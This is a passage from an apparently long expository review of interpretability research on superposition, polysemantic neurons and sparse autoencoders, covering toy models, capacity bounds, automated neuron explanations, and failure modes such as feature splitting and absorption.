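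In all the models so far, h is like a transformer's residual stream and has no neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a version with a ReLU on the middle layer, which gives it neurons. When features were dense, most neurons represented one feature each. As features became sparser, neurons began to represent several, and some models contained both kinds of neuron. This is the closest the toy models come to explaining why InceptionV1 has clean curve detectors as well as neurons like 4e:55. But Elhage and colleagues regarded this version as weak, because the middle ReLU does nothing useful in this task and training tends to produce models that bypass it when possible.

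Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the original model at a larger scale, with 10,000 equally important features and about 50 active in each input. Although the features were identical, narrow models gave some of them vectors of normal length and others vectors close to zero. As the width increased, more features got vectors of normal length, until all of them had one. The width at which this happened grew roughly as E·log(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number active at once. For these values the expression is about 265, up to a constant factor of order one, so the model needed far fewer dimensions than features. Even the narrow models represented more features than they had dimensions.

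When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the frequent ones tended to get vectors first, and the model needed more width to represent all the features. In language, a few words and topics are common and most are rare, so a model with limited width might drop rare features altogether.

### How many features can a layer hold?

The toy models show what training finds, but not how many features are possible in principle. Garg and colleagues separate two claims in the usual statement that networks store features linearly. The first, which they call linear representation, is that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions. The second, linear accessibility, is that each feature can be recovered with a single dot product. A later layer needs the second, because its neurons read their inputs only through weighted sums.

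Suppose a layer has d neurons and stores m features, of which at most k are active at once. If we allow any method of recovering the features, results from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, show that d needs to be only about k·log(m/k). The recovery method considers all the combinations of features that could have produced the activation vector and picks the one with the smallest total value. If we must recover each feature with a dot product, Garg and colleagues prove that about k²·log m neurons are enough and at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary.

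The upper bound follows from the random vectors above. The total interference from k features stays below an error ε if each overlap is smaller than ε/k. Random vectors need a number of dimensions proportional to (log m)/μ² to keep all overlaps below μ. Substituting ε/k for μ gives k²·log m divided by ε². Both this formula for dot products and the compressed sensing formula allow the number of features to grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but they differ a lot in how many features can be active together. For a million features, ignoring constants, the compressed sensing formula gives about 115 neurons for ten active features and 920 for a hundred, while the formula for dot products gives about 1,400 and 138,000.

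Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and a ReLU to each dot product doesn't improve this growth rate. This is compatible with the toy models, in which the ReLU made superposition possible, and with Guo and colleagues' model, which needed a width roughly proportional to the number of active features, not its square. Garg and colleagues use a stricter standard of success. They require every feature to be correct for every possible combination of k active features, including those in which all the interference has the same sign. In that case, k overlaps of about 1/√d add up to k/√d, which stays small only if d grows with k². Guo and colleagues measure average error on random inputs, where positive and negative interference partly cancel and the total is only about √k/√d, which stays small if d grows with k. A network trained to do well on average would probably be closer to the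 second case, but would sometimes make mistakes on unusual combinations.

Another result complicates the claim that each feature corresponds to a direction. In the framework of Garg and colleagues, a feature has a representation vector, which the layer adds when the feature is present, and a probe vector, which is used to read the feature. The two can be almost orthogonal. Features interfere only if one's probe vector overlaps with another's representation vector, so two features, say "cat" and "happy", can have similar representation vectors and still be perfectly readable. If both kinds of vector have length close to 1, however, a feature's two vectors must nearly coincide, and the vectors of different features must be nearly orthogonal.

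### Storing and computing

Storing features is easier than computing with them, but a small network can do some computation in superposition too. Elhage and colleagues trained one to compute the absolute value of each of its sparse inputs. This takes two ReLU neurons per input (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) if inputs don't share neurons, but the network learned to share them.

The known limits on computing in superposition are much tighter than those on storage. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that, for a broad class of tasks, computing M outputs in superposition takes at least about √(M·log M) neurons, according to the summary in *Spectral Superposition*. So d neurons can compute at most about d² outputs, not exponentially many. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes two constructions that compute in superposition. One, by Adler and Shavit, comes close to the quadratic limit by applying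 a threshold after each stage. The other, by Hänni and colleagues, uses extra layers to clean up interference and handles circuits with a width of about d^1.5. These results imply that a layer could hold many more features than the next layer has neurons to process. Garg and colleagues similarly point out that the next layer can take only as many dot products as it has neurons.

### When features occur together

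Most of the arguments so far assume that features are independent, but cars often appear with wheels and rarely with dogs. Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of such correlations in small models. When there was enough room, the models represented features that tended to occur together in orthogonal directions, so that they didn't interfere. With less room, the directions were close together, and with less still, the models stored only the sum of the features. Features that never occurred together often had opposite directions. This supports the reading of the car-and-dog circuit, at least in principle, because features that rarely occur together interfere least when combined.

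Correlations also affect which features share space. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared ten separately trained models in each of several settings, all with six features in two dimensions. A score of 1 means that two models have the same pattern of overlaps between specific features. The average score was 0.18 for uncorrelated features, 0.47 when features were correlated in pairs and 0.92 when they were all correlated. With 90 features in 30 dimensions, the scores were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. When the data don't favour any arrangement, different models seem to end up with different ones.

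Prieto and colleagues used more realistic data. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out common words such as prepositions, and recorded which of them appeared in each passage. They then trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues to compress these lists, treating each word as a feature. They found that interference can help when two words often appear together. The presence of one word is then evidence for the other, so an overlap between their directions moves the model's estimate of each word toward the correct value.

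For example, "December" contributes to the model's reading of "Christmas". If all twelve months appear in a passage, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. The directions for the months form a circle because each month appears more often with nearby months than with distant ones. A decoder with no ReLU explained 98% of the months' variance, even though no month was orthogonal to all the others. In the original picture, the ReLU makes overlapping features recoverable.

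Words connected with the Beatles show how this changes what a direction means. The model recovers "Beatles" and the band members' surnames fairly well in ordinary passages, explaining more than half of their variance, but very badly when one of them is the only word in the input. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reading. When similar passages don't mention the band by name, the ReLU and the negative bias suppress the false reading. The model's "Beatles" direction therefore means something closer to "this passage is probably about the Beatles" than "this word is present". Someone looking for a direction that responds only to the word would probably consider it a noisy detector, although the extra responses are part of how it works.

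Prieto and colleagues found this kind of sharing mostly in models with very few dimensions or with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Storing d features in the original way requires weights with a total squared size of about d, but exploiting correlations in the data can reduce this to about m, the number of dimensions. Both kinds of interference occurred in one model with 800 dimensions, where a linear decoder could recover at least half the variance of each of the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU. Prieto and colleagues don't have a full theory of when each mechanism dominates.

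They also chose the features themselves, as Elhage and colleagues had, so they could check each direction against a known answer. Researchers who study a real language model don't know its features in advance, so they have to infer both the features and how the model stores them from its activations.

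## Why did single neurons seem to fail in language models, and did superposition explain it?

In InceptionV1, circuits researchers could usually name a neuron by looking at what excited it. This worked much less well in the MLP layers of language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

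### Building a model with readable neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to prevent the mixing by changing the architecture. In a standard transformer, each MLP neuron's activation depends only on its own weighted sum. They replaced the usual function with one that makes neurons compete, the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns the layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest inputs get by far the largest shares. Each input is then multiplied by its share. In a layer of four neurons, inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) stay almost unchanged, inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), and inputs of (1, 1, 1, 1) become (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature with its own neuron is therefore preserved, while a feature spread thinly over many neurons nearly disappears. This should push training towards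 features that line up with neurons.

The change made the models perform like standard models 30–50% smaller. The researchers fixed this by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a whole vector of activations to a standard size. SoLU models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters then performed about as well as standard ones.

Three of the researchers then judged neurons from both sorts of model without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked it interpretable if, within a minute or two, they could find one rule or category that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable without SoLU and about 60% with it. In the 64-layer model, the shares were 33% and 42%. The researchers judged only 60 neurons of each sort, so that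 last difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

The readable neurons included one for text in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), three for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and one for numbers that count people. But the test covered only strong activations. One of the three judges, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, found about 20% of neurons in the standard models interpretable, while the other two found about 40%. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron that responds to one thing when strongly active may respond to several when weakly active.

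### What LayerNorm let back in

Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU had also hidden some features. When no neuron is strongly active, LayerNorm scales the small activations back up, so a feature that SoLU had shrunk can still affect later layers. The denominator of the softmax cancels out when LayerNorm follows it, so the model computes exactly what it would with x · exp(x) in place of SoLU. The researchers looked at the activations before LayerNorm, where these features are hard to see.

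One of them checked this on a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, examples that didn't fit were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. He did this informally and without blinding, but the effect was large. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU probably makes some features easier to read and others harder.

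They also saw the loss of performance with SoLU and its recovery with LayerNorm as "the first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for superposition, reasoning that a model does worse when it can't spread features over neurons and recovers when it can. However, they had originally added LayerNorm because they thought it might fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, which could explain some of the recovery. LayerNorm without SoLU also produced about half of the gain in readable neurons in a 16-layer model, which is odd if LayerNorm's main effect is to let hidden features through. The experiment is therefore weak evidence by itself.

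### Looking for known features

Another approach is to start with a known feature and count the neurons needed to detect it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this with probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from a layer's activations. They limited each probe to at most k neurons. If a probe does well with k = 1, one neuron is enough to detect the feature, and if it needs many more, the model probably spreads the feature across neurons. The researchers tested over 100 features, such as the language of a text, the part of speech of a word and the occupation of a named person, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

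"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" (Gurnee et al., 2023) found many features in early layers that no single neuron represented well. For example, neurons that responded to the phrase "social security" also responded to many unrelated phrases. A combination of a few neurons could still pick it out, because the unrelated phrases differed from neuron to neuron and only "social security" activated all of them. In middle layers, some neurons seemed to be dedicated to one broad property, such as whether the text is Python code. As models grew, they used fewer neurons on average to represent a feature, but this didn't hold for every feature. Some features gained their own neuron, some split into more specific features, and many stayed the same.

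This suggests that "single neurons fail in language models" is too strong, at least for the middle layers. But a probe can only distinguish a feature from the examples researchers contrast it with. If they contrast politicians with random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will look like a politician neuron. If they contrast politicians only with other people, they can't tell a politician neuron from one that responds to politics in general. Gurnee and colleagues therefore didn't claim to have shown that any neuron has only one meaning.

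### Asking GPT-4 to explain every neuron

People can't inspect hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work using GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's most capable model. They applied it to all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method has three steps:

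1. Explain. GPT-4 receives passages that strongly activate the neuron, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. Simulate. GPT-4 then receives only this description and some other passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. Score. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one that is unrelated to the real activations scores about 0.

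Scoring usually used five passages that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. Random passages alone would often contain no activity, because most neurons are rarely active.

The average score was only about 0.15, and scores fell in later layers. Bills and colleagues found 5,203 neurons, about 1.7%, with a score above 0.7. A correlation of 0.7 means that the predictions account for about half of the variation in the neuron's activations (0.7² = 0.49). In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) report about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, for a stricter threshold of 0.8.

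A neuron can get a low score for several reasons, so the 1.7% doesn't settle whether neurons in language models are unreadable, though it is often quoted as evidence that they are. A low-scoring neuron might have many meanings, one meaning that GPT-4 missed, or a meaning too complicated for a short description. OpenAI's announcement of the same title acknowledged that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores also rose when GPT-4 thought of counterexamples and revised its explanations. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's behaviour into several parts and explains each separately, which scored higher than a single explanation of the whole neuron. Some of the low scores therefore came from asking for a single description.

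### High scores can mislead too

A correlation depends mostly on the largest values. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0. The prediction misses the weaker activation, but the correlation is still about 0.97. If the weaker activation reflects the neuron's second meaning, missing it barely lowers the score.

An explanation can also be too broad. EleutherAI, an open research group, gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has high recall because it covers every case in which the unit is active, but low precision because much of the text it matches doesn't activate the unit. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes the same criticism of evaluations that check only the inputs that activate a neuron most.

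Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall for a random sample of 300 neurons with GPT-4 scores of at least 0.8. They asked another language model for words and phrases that fitted each explanation, put them in sentences and recorded whether the neuron was active. On average, 64% of the text that fitted an explanation activated its neuron (precision), and 50% of the text that activated a neuron fitted its explanation (recall). For example, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in their test sentences. Among these neurons, a higher GPT-4 score didn't predict a better result.

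Huang and colleagues also trained probes on groups of 16 neurons. A probe on neurons with similar explanations had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for a probe on 16 random neurons from the same layer. If the explanations had identified the neurons that matter most for a concept, the gap should have been much larger. They also replaced a neuron's activation with its value on a different input, and found no evidence that the model used these neurons as the explanations implied.

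The 1.7% is therefore the share of neurons whose activations GPT-4 could predict fairly well from one short description, on a mix of strongly activating and random text. The share of neurons with a single meaning may be higher or lower.

Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that were easier to explain than neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to match the explanation better, and repeated. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that directions found this way in layer 10 scored 0.718 on average, while neurons in the same layer scored 0.147. This shows that some readable directions aren't neurons. However, the comparison favours directions, because only the directions were selected for high scores.

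### Keeping features and giving up neurons

By 2023, many circuits researchers no longer treated the neuron as the basic unit of a language model. They still held that features are the basic units, and they used superposition to explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated features.

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, pointed out in the early twentieth century that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. They derive predictions from it together with other assumptions, called auxiliary hypotheses, and when a prediction fails, logic doesn't determine which assumption to give up. Researchers expected neurons to be readable because they assumed that networks are made of meaningful features and that those features line up with neurons. When many neurons in language models turned out to be hard to read, they kept the first assumption and gave up the second.

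Adding a hypothesis to save a theory can be reasonable. When Uranus didn't move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They found Neptune in 1846, close to its calculated position. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. In about 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that a new auxiliary hypothesis is an improvement if it predicts something new and at least some of its predictions are confirmed. If it only explains away the failure, he considered the research programme to be degenerating.

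Olah and colleagues had already proposed superposition for InceptionV1, so researchers didn't invent it to explain away the trouble with single neurons in language models. But the hypothesis can accommodate almost any disappointing result about neurons, because researchers can always attribute an unreadable neuron to features they haven't found yet. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people often treated superposition as the default explanation because it seemed more compelling than the alternatives, although there was little evidence for it.

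### Did superposition predict anything new?

If a layer's activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, then a sparse coding method that looks for such a set should find directions that are easier to read than neurons. The method could have found only noise, but Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer and found many readable directions. This is evidence for superposition, but readable directions would also turn up if the features were orthogonal and not lined up with the neurons. Superposition also requires more features than neurons, which is hard to test with an autoencoder because the researchers choose the size of its dictionary.

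In the toy models, rare (sparse) features share dimensions, while frequent or important ones tend to have their own. If language models work the same way, rare features should be the most spread out. Gurnee and colleagues' results fit this, since "social security" appears in few texts, while properties like being Python code hold for every token in a long document. But the two kinds of feature also differ in how abstract they are and which layers represent them, so frequency may not be the cause. A better test would compare features of the same type, such as phrases, that differ only in how often they appear in the training data.

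If the superposition hypothesis is right, a network that can't tolerate interference should have to drop features. The drop in performance when Elhage and colleagues used SoLU without LayerNorm fits this prediction, and they had expected that reducing polysemanticity might harm the models. Few other hypotheses would lead us to expect a drop equivalent to shrinking the model by 30–50%. The recovery in performance with LayerNorm is still weaker evidence, because LayerNorm could have helped in ways unrelated to superposition.

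Adversarial examples are inputs with changes too small for people to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. The toy models suggest that superposition could cause them. If a hundred features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading of the target by 1, as much as if the target were really there. An attacker could therefore cause a false reading without adding anything that looks like the target. Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis argued in 2025 that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed how vulnerable the model was, and that training a model to resist attacks changed the amount of superposition. They also found the second effect in ResNet18, an image classifier.

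The link between superposition and adversarial examples is the most interesting candidate, since researchers introduced superposition to explain neurons, not attacks. But adversarial examples were already well known in 2020, so here the hypothesis only explains a known fact. The more original prediction is that training against attacks should reduce superposition. The evidence for this in real networks is indirect, because such training changes a network in many ways and nobody has a complete list of its features. A competing view is that networks are easy to fool because they rely on real patterns in the data that people can't see.

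By Lakatos's standard, superposition did better than the hypothesized planet Vulcan, because it led to experiments that could have failed and didn't. But it doesn't yet have a confirmation as strong as the discovery of Neptune, because the results in real networks all have other plausible explanations.

### Other explanations of mixed neurons

The simplest alternative is that features are orthogonal but don't line up with neurons, as when two features lie at 45 degrees to two neurons. Rotating the layer's activations would then separate all the features. This explanation is less plausible for MLP neurons than for the residual stream, because the nonlinear function in an MLP layer makes features more likely to line up with neurons.

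Another possibility, which *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also lists, is that the network doesn't represent the features linearly. One neuron could signal a cat with activations between 1 and 2 and a car with activations between 3 and 4. It would respond to both, but neither feature would have its own direction, so a search for better directions would fail. Researchers would then have to give up the claim that features are directions as well as the claim that they are neurons.

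The neuron's meanings might also be related in a way people don't see. Elhage and colleagues couldn't completely rule out that a cat's paw and the front of a car have something in common, but they thought it was simpler to assume that the network had grouped unrelated things.

Finally, the mixing could be an accident of the random starting weights. Victor Lecomte and colleagues called this incidental polysemanticity. Each feature tends to settle on a neuron that happened to respond more strongly to it at the start, and two features sometimes settle on the same one. If n features each choose one of m neurons at random, about n²/(2m) pairs share a neuron. With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, that is about 50 pairs, even though at least 9,000 neurons have no feature.

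If the mixing is an accident, better training should remove it without hurting performance, whereas if it is superposition, which the network needs to store more features, removing it should hurt performance. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) made small models much more monosemantic, without increasing the loss, just by changing which solution training settled on. That supports the accidental explanation for at least some models. The SoLU experiment suggests the opposite for large language models, at least before Elhage and colleagues added LayerNorm. A layer could contain both kinds of mixing, so finding one in a few neurons doesn't rule out the other elsewhere in the network.

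## Do sparse autoencoders find a network's basic units?

Before turning to autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks whose neurons each had a single meaning. Even in language models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, neurons still mixed meanings.

Bricken and colleagues explained this with a model that has one neuron, either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and gives equal probability to the other three tokens in the remaining contexts, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that fires in two contexts. The small monosemantic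 models of Jermyn and colleagues had lost no performance, but Bricken and colleagues reported that this seemed to be due to the particular task. They therefore left the network unchanged and searched its activations for better directions.

### How the method works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network. Its input is the activation vector x of one layer, and its job is to output the same vector after passing it through a much wider layer in which few units are active:

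f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first line, the encoder, computes the activations f of the latents, which usually far outnumber the entries of x. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds x as a sum of directions, the columns of W_d, each multiplied by its latent's activation. The vectors b_d and bₑ are learned constants. The loss L is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, the sum of all the latent activations, weighted by λ. Researchers fix the directions at length 1 or multiply each fᵢ in the penalty by the length of its direction. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate.

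With more latents than neurons, infinitely many combinations of latents would give the same x. The penalty, a rough stand-in for the number of active latents, picks one. It also makes the autoencoder always underestimate how strongly a direction is present. If x is 3 times a single direction of length 1, for example, the loss is (3 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 3 − λ/2. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents for each input.

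Stronger algorithms for finding sparse sums exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features the network can't read. This is less of a concern with an autoencoder, because its encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer. Training also doesn't use what the later layers do with x, so if a latent that responds to Arabic text also makes Arabic tokens more likely, the training procedure didn't create that effect.

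### The first dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, using eight billion activation vectors. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents. They studied one with 4,096 latents most closely, setting aside 460 of its latents that were never or almost never active.

One of the other latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron that correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone inspecting neurons one by one would have missed it. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens.

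To find out whether such cases were typical, one of the researchers rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Earlier ratings had concentrated on the strongest activations, so he scored 412 samples taken from evenly spaced levels of activation. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where a score above 8 meant that a unit was quite interpretable and 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. He was only one judge and had a stake in the result, but Claude, Anthropic's language model, also predicted the activity of latents better than that of neurons. When Claude used descriptions of the units to identify which tokens they made more likely, it was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%.

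A one-layer model is a favourable case because the MLP layer's output feeds almost directly into the scores for the next token, which makes it easy to find directions with a tidy effect on the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied the residual streams of two deeper models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Using the method that Bills and colleagues had used on GPT-2 XL, they scored 150 each of latents, single coordinates, random directions, and directions found by principal and independent component analysis. Latents scored much higher than the others, but their lead shrank with depth. Independent component analysis had caught up by layer 4, and in the last layer latents were barely ahead of any of the alternatives.

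Absolute scores were also modest. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

### Scaling up, and what stayed unexplained

In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) reported dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One latent was for the Golden Gate Bridge, and others were for errors in code and functions that add numbers. In a random sample of latents, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so the method wasn't just rediscovering neurons. A month later, Gao and colleagues published a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

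None of these dictionaries reproduces its layer exactly. The studies measured the shortfall in different ways, so the rows below can't be compared directly.

| Dictionary | Latents | What it leaves unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bricken and colleagues, main dictionary | 4,096 | 21% of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction |
| Bricken and colleagues, largest size | 131,072 | 5.5% of that contribution |
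| Templeton and colleagues | 1 to 34 million | Up to 35% of the variance in activations |
| Gao and colleagues | 16 million | With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicts only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power |

The last row shows how much the choice of measure matters. Bricken and colleagues compared the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from deleting the layer's activations. By that measure, the GPT-4 dictionary recovers 98.2%. But deleting the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good in comparison, and the missing 1.8% is equivalent to losing a very large amount of training.

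More latents reduce the error, though perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues found that their curves of error against dictionary size fitted much better with an added constant, which represents error that would remain however large the dictionary. They suggested that activations may contain some other kind of structure, or noise. They also noted that a low error alone proves little. An infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation vector, but we would learn nothing about the network from it.

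Large dictionaries also miss some of the model's knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were ever active. Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the training data. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of live latents, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents for an even chance. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature this way would take much more computing power than training the model had. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah compared the undiscovered rare features to dark matter and guessed that there were at least a hundred times as many as the 13 million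 his team had found.

If the method is sound and the autoencoders are merely too small, larger ones could close these gaps. Other results raise doubts about the latents the autoencoders do find.

### Splitting

The 512-latent dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had one latent for base64 text, the 4,096-latent dictionary had three, and the next size up had many more. In one of the larger dictionaries for the same one-layer model, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical prose. Templeton and colleagues found that a San Francisco latent split into two and then eleven as the dictionary grew.

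Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the network has some ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary covers each cluster with a single latent. On this view, a larger dictionary shows the same features at a higher resolution, and the exact number of latents matters little. But the splits didn't always form a tree, because latents sometimes merged from one dictionary size to the next, which is odd if only the resolution changes. Bricken and colleagues also allowed that some features may have more than one dimension, in which case they could be split into narrower latents indefinitely.

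Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any dictionary could be the correct set of units. When they added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, some represented the same information as latents already there, but others lowered the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first and found that many latents were sums of simpler parts. For example, a latent for Einstein split into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people.

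Together, these results suggest that there may be no dictionary size at which the list of latents is both complete and made of simple parts, because a bigger dictionary misses less but contains more compound latents. A compound latent could still be real if the network treats Einstein as a unit. The second autoencoder can't settle that, because it is also trained to find sparse descriptions.

### Absorption

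*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) described a failure that is harder to notice than splitting. The researchers looked for latents that detect the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using dictionaries that Google DeepMind had published. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on the word "short", although the model can identify that word's first letter.

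A second latent, for the word "short" in its various spellings, had taken over. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Chanin and colleagues found that switching it off hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

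The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and both are present on the word "short". A dictionary with one latent for each direction has to activate both at a strength of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the second latent instead points halfway between the two directions, the dictionary needs only that latent, at a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect either way. Since "short" always starts with S, the merged latent never adds "starts with S" where it doesn't apply, and the first latent can stay inactive whenever the second is active.

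Chanin and colleagues tested this in a setting where they knew the true features. They put four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, so there was no superposition to undo, and trained an autoencoder with exactly four latents. When the features were independent, it recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only together with another, its latent absorbed the more general feature, and the general latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. So an autoencoder can get features wrong when some imply others, even if every feature is a direction and features are sparse. Such implications must be very common, since, for example, dogs are animals and Python is code.

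Absorption appeared in every language-model dictionary tested, several hundred in all, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. In the first-letter task, the sparsest dictionaries tended to have latents that were rarely wrong when they fired but missed many cases, while the least sparse tended to have latents that caught most cases but often fired wrongly. No dictionary matched an ordinary linear probe trained on the same activations.

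More abstract latents have gaps too, though the cause is less clear. Nicholas Turner and two colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for how relevant each was to a concept, then checked the latents that *Scaling Monosemanticity* had presented as examples. On most of the snippets clearly about the concept, the latent didn't fire. The one for brain sciences didn't fire on a passage about how nerve fibres regrow after injury. Other latents often covered part of the gap, but the researchers couldn't account for every clear instance by adding up latents they understood. A label like "brain sciences" therefore describes what is usually present when the latent fires, but it doesn't reliably predict when the latent will fire.

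### The same network, two dictionaries

An autoencoder's training also starts from random weights. If it uncovers units that already exist in the network, the starting weights shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed between training runs. For an MLP layer of Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared only about 30% of their latents.

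The proportion of shared latents depends on the method. Autoencoders with the sum penalty agreed more than those that keep the k largest latents, even at equal sparsity, though the second kind usually reconstructs better. Two dictionaries could overlap little and both be correct if the network has many millions of features and each dictionary, with room for 131,000, contains a different sample. That would explain missing latents, but it less easily explains how two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well from different latents. This would be expected if many sparse descriptions are nearly equally good. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

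### A network that has learned nothing

Readable latents might also come mostly from the text rather than the network. To test this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained a dictionary on its activations. Many of the latents fired on single tokens. Others fired on scattered parts of recognisable contexts, such as code, and the researchers couldn't find a sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

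*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison with automated scoring and larger models. Latents from transformers with random weights scored about as well as latents from trained ones, and the usual measures of dictionary quality were also broadly similar.

This finding and the earlier control can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most passages, and random layers don't destroy that sparsity. A latent that fires on the word "file" is easy to describe and gets a high score whether or not the network has learned anything. The finding therefore weakens the case for the scores more than the case for the dictionaries. Much of the evidence from 2023 and 2024 was that latents score higher than neurons, but a test that an untrained network can pass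 doesn't show that latents are units of a learned computation. The effects of latents on the output are better evidence because they depend on weights shaped by training.

### Simple methods did as well or better

If latents were a network's own units, they should be good tools for detecting and changing what the network represents. In 2025 several groups compared them with much simpler tools.

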